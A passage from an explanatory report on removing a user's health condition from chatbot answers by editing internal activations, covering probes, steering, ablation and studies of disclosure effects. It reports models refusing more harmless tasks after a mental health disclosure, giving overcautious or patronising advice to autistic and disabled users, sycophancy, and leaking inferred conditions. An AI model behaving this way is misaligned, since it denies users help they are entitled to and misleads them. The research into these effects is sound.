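# Removing the Influence of a Health Condition or Other Personal Attribute from a Chatbot's Answers by Editing Its Internal Representations

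## Where a chatbot holds what it knows about a user

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. That text includes everything the user has typed, so a fact users mention about themselves can change the answers to unrelated questions. Someone who once mentioned type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, may later ask for help with a hotel booking and find that the chatbot has added a request for a refrigerator. The user may welcome this, or may prefer an answer written as if the condition had never come up.

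One proposed remedy is to edit the long lists of numbers that the model computes between question and answer. Interpretability researchers, who study these numbers, have found patterns in them that vary with a user's age, gender or race. If some pattern also represents a health condition, software could remove it while the model writes, and the user could turn the removal on or off. In this report, an *attribute* is any fact about the user whose effect on the answers is in question. Most published experiments study race, gender and age in models small enough for a university laboratory to run, and the case for health conditions rests largely on analogy with these experiments.

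### From the sentence to the next word

Suppose a user types "I have type 1 diabetes" and, a few messages later, "What should I cook tonight?" The software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The first sentence becomes about six tokens. The software then looks up each token's list of numbers in a table that covers the model's whole vocabulary. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. At this stage, the list for "diabetes" is the same whether the word comes from a patient's message or a textbook.

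The lists then pass through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that most interpretability researchers now use. Each token has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. A layer does not replace the list. It reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for editing models, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

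x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the layer and x″ is the stream as it leaves. An *activation* is the value of this list for one token at one layer. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting list and everything the earlier layers added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

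The *attention* step moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens before it and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into that token's stream. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "cook" in the later question can take in "diabetes" from the earlier sentence, but not the reverse. The feed-forward step works on each token separately. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a kind of look-up memory, in which certain patterns in the stream trigger the addition of whatever training has associated with them.

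A 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, which the same survey describes, showed both steps. They garbled the words "Space Needle" with random noise, so that the model no longer completed a sentence about the tower with "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. The ones that mattered were in the early feed-forward steps at the tower's name and in later attention steps at the last token. The model retrieved the fact at the name and then moved it to the last token, where it produced the answer. A model plausibly handles "diabetes" the same way, adding associations such as insulin and carbohydrates to the stream at the word itself and then moving them to the end of the question. But the experiment traced facts about the world, and a model may handle a fact about the user differently.

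At the last token of the question, the model converts its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. An earlier mention of diabetes may raise the probability of "low-carb" relative to "creamy". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a user's background at the question's last token because its activation already draws on every earlier turn. But attention can return to "diabetes" with each new token, so removing the information from the last activation once leaves its source in place.

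### Three routes into the context

Engineers call the text the model processes for a given answer the model's *context*. A health condition enters the context most simply when the user states it, as above.

The application can also insert information about the user, because many chatbots keep notes, called *memory*, and place them in later conversations. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) compares this to handing the model its notes again and again. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and 35% of the participants had entries containing health information. These figures describe an older design. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer one that compiles memory in the background from ordinary conversation.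 Claude, by contrast, leaves health out of its memory unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Finally, the model can infer the condition from *cues*, which are things in a conversation that suggest an attribute without stating it. It can also use *proxies*, such as the name of a medicine, which correlate with the attribute closely enough to reveal it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the *user model* as the sum of a model's inferences about the person it is talking to.

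Yan and colleagues tested whether hints about a user's race, gender or age change a chatbot's film recommendations. They used pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained hints such as foods, hobbies or cultural references, and the other contained neutral filler. Neither stated the user's identity, and both ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or was a child shifted the recommendations in all five models tested, while hints that the user was White did not shift them in any.

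The closest evidence on health comes from *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which combined memory with inference. It placed three records of a user's activities in an assistant's memory, from which a reader could infer a condition such as diabetes without being told. The assistant then wrote routine messages to other people about hotels, flights and meals. In the diabetes cases, the messages mentioned carbohydrate counts and a mini-fridge for medication. When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive attribute, but a second model that saw only the messages guessed it within three tries 25.2 percentage points more often than in a control without the records. The scoring was lenient, since a hit in any of five sampled replies counted, and the figure is an average over ten attributes that include religions and financial distress. Still, a recent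 commercial model was clearly adjusting its messages to attributes that nobody had stated.

The model receives the attribute as text, whether the user states it, a memory note records it, or cues in the conversation suggest it. An edit to the activations therefore acts on the same kind of representation in each case, though hints scattered over five messages probably produce a weaker one than the word "diabetes".

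### The user's illness and the model's medical knowledge

The model learns in training that type 1 diabetes requires insulin. This knowledge is stored in the *weights*, or parameters, the billions of fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes, and it is there for every user. The fact that a particular user has type 1 diabetes is in the context, and it is gone once the software stops supplying the text. Loomba and Leong point out that conversation almost never changes the weights. A company could instead train a model further on one person's data, in which case deleting text would no longer remove the attribute. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, mentions such training as an alternative to its own method of inserting descriptions of the user as text.

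Someone who asks a chatbot to leave their diabetes out of its dinner suggestions still expects a correct answer about what insulin does. The chatbot should therefore ignore the fact that the user has diabetes, which is in the context, but keep using its medical knowledge, which is stored in the weights. The two are harder to separate in the activations. When the model processes the word "diabetes", it adds associations from the weights to the same residual stream that carries the information about who has the illness. An edit that removed everything related to diabetes would therefore also damage the answer about insulin. An edit's *selectivity* is the extent to which it removes the intended effect while leaving other information in use, and nothing in the design of these models guarantees it.

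### Concepts as directions

Editing an attribute out of 5,120 numbers requires some idea of how those numbers represent it. Researchers usually adopt the *linear representation hypothesis* as a working assumption. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation's distance along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. For a property that a person either has or lacks, such as a diagnosis, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the distance as roughly the amount of evidence for the property in the input.

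Imagine a model whose activations hold only two numbers, so that each is a point on graph paper. With no mention of diabetes, the question about dinner gives the point (5, 0). With the mention it gives (8, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which is five units long, and dividing by five gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To find how far a point lies along this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

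- without the mention, 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3
- with the mention, 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 8

Diabetes is represented by a combination of both coordinates rather than by either one alone. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the diabetes direction and might stand for how far the question concerns cooking. Both points score 4 along it, so the mention of diabetes moved the point without changing its cooking score. An edit along the diabetes direction would also leave that score unchanged.

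Graph paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) showed mathematically that the number of concepts a model can store and read out in this way may grow exponentially with the number of its neurons. However, when two directions point partly the same way, an edit to one also shifts the other. The directions for "this user has diabetes" and "this text is about diabetes" probably overlap in this way.

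The hypothesis has known exceptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that all concepts are directions, which counterexamples contradict, from the claim that some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. One group of researchers found no linear pattern for pairs that seldom occur together in the training text, such as companies and their chief executives. The survey lists linear evidence for concepts including gender, political leaning and sentiment, but no health condition appears in its table, either for or against. Lee and colleagues also argue that asking whether a concept is a direction makes sense only for a stated concept, model, layer and set of test data. On that view, a clean direction for gender in one model is weak evidence about diabetes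 in another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that the claim about all concepts is almost certainly false, but that directions approximate some concepts well enough to keep using them.

Four tools build on this picture.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled conversations to detect whether an attribute is present. On the graph paper, it would be a line separating (8, 4) from (5, 0). If a probe works, the activations contain information about the attribute, but Lee and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the model uses that information to write its answer.

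**Steering** means changing a model's activations during generation to change its output. Subtracting (3, 4) from (8, 4) puts the point back at (5, 0). In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-Chat-13B by age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After it was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

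**Ablation** removes a direction, usually by setting the distance along it to zero. Both points then land on (3.2, −2.4), where the diabetes score is 0 and the cooking score is still 4. Later layers can no longer distinguish the two conversations, but their shared point differs from the ordinary conversation's original point, which had a diabetes score of 3.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that represents each activation using a few *features* from a list, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, and then reconstructs the activation from those features. It is trained without being given any concepts to find, and researchers inspect and label the features afterwards. If one feature stood for diabetes, an editor could switch it off, although Zhang and colleagues warn that small reconstruction errors can add up and change what the model does.

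### Who can reach the activations

All four tools require access to the model's activations. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own hardware and insert a few lines of code between two layers. Chen and colleagues chose Llama-2-Chat-13B for this reason. The five models Yan and colleagues studied, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, are also open-weight.

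ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are *hosted*, meaning that users send text to a company's servers and get text back. The activations exist only on those servers, where the company can edit them. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers increased the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model's output shifted towards the bridge. The settings available to users act on text and on instructions about it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an option to stop the chatbot mentioning a remembered fact. It says this reduces later references without deleting the chat or file the fact came from. To edit the activations, a user has to run an open-weight model or rely on the company to build the control.

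## Deciding which effects of a health condition to remove

A chatbot that remembers a user's diagnosis can add unwanted carbohydrate counts to a recipe for guests, but it can also add a necessary warning to an answer about a new medicine. Before anyone edits the model's activations, someone has to decide which of these effects to remove. That decision starts with how disclosing a condition changes a model's answers, which researchers have measured for only a few conditions.

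### What changes when a user discloses a condition

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether one sentence about mental health changes how well a model completes a task. The eight models worked as *agents*, which can plan over several steps and use tools such as search. The 176 tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests with harmless counterparts. Only the harmless versions are relevant to this section.

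Yildirim ran each task in three versions. One contained the task alone. Another put a short biography in front of it, describing a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. The last used the same biography and added "I have a mental health condition." GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each result against a list of requirements. For several models the average score on the harmless tasks fell at each step:

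| Model | Task alone | Neutral biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

Adding the biography, which contained nothing about health, caused more than half of each drop. Opus 4.5 lost about 9 points with the biography and about 6 more with the disclosure. Someone comparing only the first and last columns would have attributed all 15 points to the mental health condition.

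Testing eight models also makes a false positive more likely, so Yildirim applied a standard correction for multiple tests. After the correction, the neutral biography reliably lowered the scores of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but adding the disclosure did not reliably lower any model's score. All eight average scores fell with the disclosure, which hints at a small real effect. But the models worked on the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would provide. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with newer models, which may behave differently.

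Part of the fall came from refusals. Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the neutral one and 46.0% with the disclosure. Those rates are high because the tasks resemble malicious ones, and it would probably refuse a request for a recipe far less often. GPT-5.2's refusal rate rose by only 4.5 points across the two steps while its score fell by 10.4, so it probably also did worse on some of the tasks it attempted.

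The closest result for a condition such as diabetes comes from a smaller test on three of the models. Yildirim replaced the mental health sentence with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability". Neither sentence reliably changed the scores on harmless tasks compared with the neutral biography. With the chronic condition sentence, the changes ranged from a 0.1-point rise to a 2.3-point drop. The mental health sentence lowered the scores of DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.6 and 5.0 points. Those two drops are borderline, because they were significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across three models but not across eight. This suggests that mentioning an unnamed chronic illness has little effect on a model's competence at such tasks, though a named illness might have more.

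*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, also depends partly on having a profile and partly on what the profile contains. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) took 1,000 requests that had drawn sycophantic answers and repeated them under 20 personalisation conditions. In 57.8% of cases the sycophancy was a general tendency, and in 5.5% it was specific to certain profiles. The profile's contents still mattered when a question touched on a stated preference, since reversing the preference reversed 94.8% of the answers. Suppressing one attribute will therefore not give a user the answers of someone who has no profile, so the fair comparison is the same profile without that attribute.

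Advice shifts much more than task scores do. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, asked six models for help with everyday social decisions, with and without a statement that the user is autistic. Autism is not an illness, but disclosing it raises the same question about what a model should do with the information. The researchers wrote a dilemma for each of 12 documented stereotypes about autistic people. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. The models then wrote variations to make 120 scenarios per stereotype, and each model answered every scenario ten times with the disclosure and ten times without it.

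The disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Most of the strong shifts were towards caution and avoidance. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user was autistic and 15.5% of the time otherwise. Averaged over the six models, the disclosure made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. DeepSeek-V3 became nearly four times as likely to recommend a familiar favourite over something new, and five of the models became more likely to recommend staying home over going on a date. The advice hardly changed in scenarios about honesty or low intelligence. The models are older than the ones Yildirim tested, and they had to pick one of two options, which real users seldom ask for.

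Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious at an answer that discouraged asking someone out, while another thought it made some sense in the circumstances. One participant valued advice that would not push them towards burnout, but another said of the cautious advice, "It's not helping you be you." Some changed their minds after reading the model's reasons, and the same person could find caution helpful in one scenario and patronising in another. Only one said they would not tell a chatbot about their autism. An editor therefore cannot assume that everybody would want a measured shift removed, even if it is large.

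### Influence as a difference between answers

These experiments share a definition. The *influence* of an attribute is the difference between the answers a model gives with the attribute and the answers it gives without it, with everything else equal. Let f be some measurable property of an answer, such as whether it advises declining an invitation. For a given request in a given conversation,

influence on f = (average of f with the attribute) − (average of f without it)

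The averages are necessary because a model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same request vary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and social invitations, the influence is 74.4 − 15.5 = 58.9 percentage points. Wohn and colleagues divide this by the larger of the two rates, which gives 0.79. Their version makes scenarios easier to compare, but it scores a change from 5% to 10% as 0.5, even though only one answer in twenty has changed. The plain difference is better for estimating how many answers an edit would alter.

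The definition also describes a perfect edit. Such an edit makes the model's average for every property the user wants freed from the condition equal to the average without the condition, while leaving the average for every property the user wants to keep unchanged.

Keeping everything else equal is difficult. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 500 expert-level questions after 26 different disclosures of disability. In 16 of the disclosures, the user first asked for help with something like a screen reader and then asked the expert question in the same conversation. The comparison answer came from a conversation with no earlier message. A difference between the two answers could therefore come from the disability or from having just discussed software settings. A better control would have opened with a request for technical help unrelated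 to disability.

Upadhyay and colleagues combined several measures of lost content into an index, which would also average above zero if disclosure had no effect. Most of the measures count a loss when the answer after disclosure has less of something but count nothing when it has more. Suppose a model answers the same prompt twice and the number of technical terms differs only by chance. The second answer will have fewer terms half the time, which counts as a loss, and more terms the other half, which counts as zero, so the average loss is positive. The researchers did not compare control answers with each other, which would have shown how much of the index was due to chance.

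Two of its results do not depend on the index, and they show that the models did simplify their answers, though by how much remains uncertain. The reading level of the answers fell by about 0.86 of a US school grade after disclosure, on a measure that counts rises as well as falls. When 100 people with relevant background judged pairs of answers, they chose the one written without the disclosure as giving better access to the knowledge in 82.4% of 300 comparisons.

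### Mention, tone, substance and refusal

A user's health condition can affect what the model says about the condition, how it addresses the user, what it recommends or explains, and whether it helps at all. The user may object to one of these effects and welcome another.

A *mention* is anything in an answer that refers to the condition or reveals it. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) includes three faults of this kind in its scoring scheme for health answers. An answer can force a connection, for instance by framing a medical problem around the user's unrelated hobby. It can repeatedly use explanatory openings such as "Since you". Or it can bring up a detail so personal that it feels intrusive. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest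 in cosmetic facial surgery. An answer can also reveal a condition without naming it, as with the mini-fridge in the travel messages that Huang and colleagues tested.

*Tone* covers warmth, simplicity of language and condescension. Several of Wohn and colleagues' participants found the answers for autistic users colder or more clinical, and one asked whether the model was writing for Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*. The same participants often liked how concrete these answers were, so part of the change in style was worth keeping. Upadhyay and colleagues found that answers were more patronising for autism, ADHD and dyslexia than for sensory or motor disabilities, while the difference in how much content was lost was too small to be reliable. Some of the study's messages about cognitive disabilities also asked for plain language, which might explain part of the difference in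 tone.

*Substance* is the advice, facts and reasoning. In one of Upadhyay and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, a formula for pricing financial options. Without a disclosure, the model derives it step by step. If the user has previously asked about a screen reader, the model instead gives an explanation without equations, makes a comparison to insurance and offers to go through the mathematics. Screen readers can read out well-formatted equations, so the change serves no purpose. The example is extreme. On the study's index, answers about physics and mathematics changed most, and answers about medicine changed least.

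*Refusal* includes declining a request and abandoning a task partway through. Yildirim's figures for Opus 4.5 show this effect most clearly, although the increase in refusals due to the disclosure alone was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Removing one kind of influence can leave the others in place and make them harder to notice. If a chatbot stops mentioning a user's autism but still advises them to stay home, nothing in the answer shows the user why the advice is so cautious. A setting that stops a chatbot from mentioning a remembered fact, like the one OpenAI offers for ChatGPT's memory, does not by itself ensure that the fact stops affecting the advice.

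### When the influence is worth keeping

The case for keeping health information is strongest where a standard answer could hurt someone. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that contained no personal details. A judge model rated the safety of each answer twice, once for an unspecified user and once for a person whose circumstances were described in a profile written by healthcare and finance professionals. For highly vulnerable people, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the judge had their profiles.

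An edit that perfectly suppressed a user's condition would produce roughly this kind of answer, which is sensible for most people but not tailored to anyone. The size of the drop warrants some caution because a model judged the answers, without a formal check against human experts, and the vulnerable profiles combined illness with problems such as debt and isolation. In a further experiment, Kempermann and colleagues put some of the personal details into the questions, and the answers still scored below the rating for an unspecified user. A chatbot therefore needs this information to give a safe answer, though having it does not guarantee one.

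Sometimes a health condition should lead a chatbot to refuse a request. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a given profile. Its 157 profiles include diabetes. In one example, a user with depression asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous. The 18 models tested, all now outdated, refused only 18.6% of the risky requests on average. However, the benchmark's standard for a correct refusal is open to dispute. In another example, buying the ingredients for a margarita counts as risky for a user with depression. Many adults with depression would find a refusal there as patronising as the advice to stay home from a party.

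In many cases between these, the right answer depends on the task and the person. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi and Aiersilan, 2026) audited six models' advice on giving up smoking. All six named approved prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Some of that gap is correct if a medicine is approved only for adults. Five of the models also gave fewer facts to users who claimed healthcare expertise than to users who claimed none, which is harder to defend.

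Wohn and colleagues argue that ignoring a disclosure entirely would be strange or even dismissive, because people usually disclose in the hope of getting a different answer. That argument holds when the disclosure is part of the question, but it is weaker when a memory system has carried over a diagnosis from last month. Disabled users interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) described such information turning up in tasks where it did not belong. A reasonable test is whether this user, making this request, would want the condition to affect this part of the answer. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, applies a simple version of this test by counting any personal reference as a fault when the question does not call for one.

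The edit can also target a quality of the advice, such as caution, instead of the attribute. Wohn and colleagues suggest a steering-based slider that would let users choose between comforting advice and advice that encourages them to take opportunities. An autistic user who wants bolder advice could then leave the disclosure in place and turn down the caution. This suits a user with one complaint about the advice, but it doesn't help someone who wants the condition kept out of a letter.

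### The condition and its proxies

Suppose a user writes "I have type 1 diabetes", later adds "My insulin pump alarm woke me at four", and then asks for a dinner plan. Suppose also that 20% of the model's plans are low in carbohydrates when neither sentence is present, 70% when only the pump sentence is, and 75% when both are (these figures are invented). Deleting only the diabetes statement lowers the rate by 5 percentage points, so the condition seems to have almost no influence. Deleting both sentences lowers it by 55 points. The model infers diabetes from the pump sentence alone, so the diabetes statement adds little.

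The 5 points measure the effect of the stated condition while its proxies stay fixed. The 55 points also include whatever the model infers from the proxies. A user who does not want dinner planned around diabetes wants something close to the full 55 points removed, so an edit that removes only the effect of the explicit statement would disappoint them.

But 55 is probably too high, because a proxy also carries information unrelated to the diagnosis. The sentence about the pump also reveals that the user slept badly, so the model might reasonably suggest a quick meal. A good edit would block the inference from the pump to the diagnosis but let the model use the fact that the user slept badly. Many people without diabetes ask for low-carbohydrate recipes, and a user who states that preference expects the chatbot to follow it. If the user asks whether an insulin pump can go through an airport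 scanner, removing every word that predicts diabetes would also remove what the user is asking about.

The autism study gives some evidence that a label can affect a chatbot's advice separately from the traits people associate with it. Wohn and colleagues also ran their scenarios with statements such as "I have poor social skills" and the opposite. These traits changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations. If disclosing autism changed the advice only by making the model assume the user had these traits, the scenarios most affected by a trait should also be most affected by the label. But the correlation between the two effects averaged only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. Much of the label's effect therefore had some other cause, and an edit that removed only the stereotyped traits would probably leave that part in place.

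Some users already draw this distinction. Participants in Taheri and colleagues' study tended to tell a chatbot what they needed for a task, and to name their disability only when asking medical questions. An edit that removes the influence of a diagnosis should preserve the influence of a stated need. For example, the chatbot should still treat "I have to eat every four hours" as an instruction, even though it also hints at a condition.

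### Equal results for two groups

Removing a condition's influence on a chatbot's answers is a different goal from making the answers similar, on average, for users with and without the condition. Suppose a chatbot tells every user over 50, and nobody else, to see a doctor before starting a training plan. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of users with type 2 diabetes are over 50, compared with 30% of other users. Users with diabetes are then twice as likely to get the advice, but the diagnosis has no influence on it, since adding or deleting the diagnosis would change nobody's answer. To make the two rates equal, the chatbot would have to find out who has diabetes and give different advice to people of the same age.

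A health condition can also influence a chatbot's individual answers even when the averages for users with and without the condition are equal. For example, a chatbot might refuse more questions about exercise and fewer about travel from users with diabetes than from other users, but have the same overall refusal rate for both groups.

Comparing groups can show whether a product serves people with diabetes as well as it serves others. The user in this report has a narrower goal, which is to get the same answer to the same question whether or not the chatbot knows about the condition. Only a comparison of otherwise identical conversations can establish that. The user wants this only for some tasks, so removing the condition's influence from every task would also be a failure.

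### A meal plan, a cover letter and a marathon

A user with type 1 diabetes might ask a chatbot for a week's meal plan, a cover letter for a job application and a training schedule for a first marathon. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers a scale for deciding how much a remembered fact, such as diabetes, should count in an answer. The chatbot should *ignore* a fact that the user would almost never think of when making the request. A fact that the user might think of can *support* the answer, and one that the user would inevitably think of should *dominate* it. For example, a liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may help with a restaurant order, while being vegetarian determines what the user can order.

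Diabetes should normally be the main influence on the meal plan. The amount of insulin someone needs for a meal depends largely on its carbohydrate content, so the plan is more useful if it lists the carbohydrates in each portion. The user might still object to a lecture on sugar or to being addressed like a child. And if the meals are for visiting friends, the user may want ordinary recipes.

The diagnosis should, by contrast, have no effect on the cover letter. Diabetes has no bearing on whether the user can write reports or manage a budget, and it is up to the user whether to tell an employer. The letter should not mention diabetes or hint at it, for example with a line about overcoming health challenges. It should also be as ambitious as the letter the model would have written without the diagnosis. One exception is a user applying to a diabetes charity, who may want to write about living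 with the condition and will presumably ask for that.

The marathon schedule does not fit anywhere on the scale, because the condition should dominate the safety instructions and have no effect on the goal. Long runs can lower blood glucose to a dangerous level, so the schedule should cover checking it and carrying fast-acting carbohydrates. The diagnosis alone is no reason to propose a 10-kilometre race instead, set a slower target or refuse to write the schedule. No study cited here has tested whether models lower the goals of runners with diabetes, but the shift towards caution in advice to autistic users makes this worth checking.

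The marathon example is probably the hardest of the three to get right, because diabetes looks relevant to every line of a running schedule but to hardly any line of a cover letter. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark in which several users share a system of agents, found that the agents had much more trouble holding back details that looked relevant to the task but should not have counted than details that were plainly unrelated. The parallel is loose, since the benchmark concerns privacy and decisions among several people.

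### Writing the specification

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) shows one way to record such decisions. The benchmark gives invented users more than 100 attributes each, including health conditions, and sets tasks such as writing to a doctor, an employer or a landlord. Each pairing of attribute and task is labelled as necessary to share or inappropriate to share. GPT-5 assigned the labels while playing three kinds of people, who ranged from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. Where the three disagreed, the researchers left the pairing unlabelled and did not score it. Many pairings that involve health depend on personal preference, and while a benchmark can skip these, someone editing a chatbot's representations has to ask the user about them. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, scores leaks against the user's own policy.

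The results also show why one label per task is not enough. GPT-5 shared 56.6% of the necessary attributes. Of the attributes it should sometimes have withheld, it revealed 25.1% in the wrong place at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. Its typical mistake was to share too much about the right subject. When writing to a financial aid office, for example, it included most of the financial details the office needed and some the office did not need. A specification for diabetes has the same problem in the marathon schedule, where only some of the condition's effects should be removed. A fixed rule such as "never use the diagnosis" also fails when the task changes, a point that *It Takes Two* (2026) makes about the same benchmark.

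For the user with type 1 diabetes, the specification could read as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | This user has type 1 diabetes, whether the user states it, a memory note records it or the model infers it from a proxy such as an insulin pump. |
| Tasks in which to suppress it | Cover letters and other requests unrelated to food, medicines, exercise or symptoms. Meals for other people. In training schedules, only its effect on the goal, the pace and the willingness to help. |
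| Information to keep | Medical knowledge about diabetes. Another person's diabetes. Needs and preferences that the user states directly. The diagnosis itself in the user's own meal plans, in safety instructions and whenever the user describes symptoms. |
| Tolerated residue | In cover letters, no mention or hint, and otherwise no more difference than between two answers written without the diagnosis. In training schedules, slightly more cautious wording and one suggestion to consult a doctor. |

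The attribute is a fact about one person, so it does not include medical knowledge or other people's diagnoses. If the user and their daughter both have diabetes, an answer about the daughter's school lunches should still take her diagnosis into account, even while the edit suppresses the user's.

The entry on symptoms guards against the most dangerous mistake, which is suppressing the diagnosis when the user reports symptoms it could explain. Someone working on a cover letter may write that they feel shaky and cannot concentrate. Most people might need a break, but for a person who takes insulin, these can be signs of low blood glucose that needs treatment at once. If the software turned on suppression when the task began, it would still be suppressing the diagnosis when this message arrived. The specification therefore has to apply to each message.

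An edit needs a limit on how much influence may remain, because no edit will bring every difference to exactly zero, and even two unedited answers differ by chance. The limit should vary with the kind of influence. A single mention of diabetes in a letter to an employer cannot be taken back, so the user may accept none in a thousand letters. A slightly gentler tone in a training schedule does little harm. Setting these limits requires judging harm, which the user is better placed to do than the person who builds the edit.

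Limiting the differences between answers is not enough, because two answers can match by being equally poor. Yousefi and Aiersilan tried a short instruction that set a *factual floor*, a list of core medical facts that every user should receive when they are relevant, while tone and wording remained free to adapt. The instruction narrowed the differences between users in all six models, but the total number of facts rose in some models and fell in others. Similarly, an edit to the activations could make the marathon schedule identical with and without the diagnosis and drop the advice on blood glucose from both. The specification should therefore list the facts that the answer must still contain for each task where the condition matters.

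## Finding an attribute in the model's activations

The specification defines what to suppress, but none of the 5,120 numbers in an activation is labeled "diabetes". Researchers have to find a pattern that varies with the diagnosis and then show that the model's answers depend on it. They have done both for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in small open-weight models, but have barely begun to do so for illness.

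### Training a probe

The search usually starts with a probe. For diabetes, a researcher would collect several hundred conversations, label each one according to whether the user has the condition, run them all through the model and save the activation at one chosen token in every layer. For each layer, the researcher then fits a *logistic regression*, a formula that turns an activation h into a probability p that the user has diabetes:

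p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and w·h is the multiply-and-add score from the graph-paper example. b sets the score at which the probability passes 50%. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels the highest possible probability. In that example, the diabetes direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). If b = −5.5, the conversation that mentions diabetes has w·h = 8 and p of about 92%, while the one that doesn't has w·h = 3 and p of about 8%. Because the weights form a direction, every probe can also be tried for steering or ablation.

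A probe with 5,120 weights trained on 500 conversations can almost always fit its labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on new conversations, which should come from other users and preferably cover other topics. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels is a quick further check, since it should then do no better than chance on new conversations.

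Small training sets can be enough to train an accurate probe. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on 442 to 1,282 short introductions per attribute. In all three models they tested, accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers. The task was easy, though, because the introductions either stated the attribute outright or omitted it, and followed a limited set of templates.

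The researcher also has to choose which token's activation to read. In 2024, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of conversations with Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained their reading probes on the activation there. The added sentence prompts the model to combine whatever it has inferred about the user's age. However, the probe then measures the model while it is predicting an age, and the model may represent the user differently during another task, such as planning a trip.

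### Probes that read the topic

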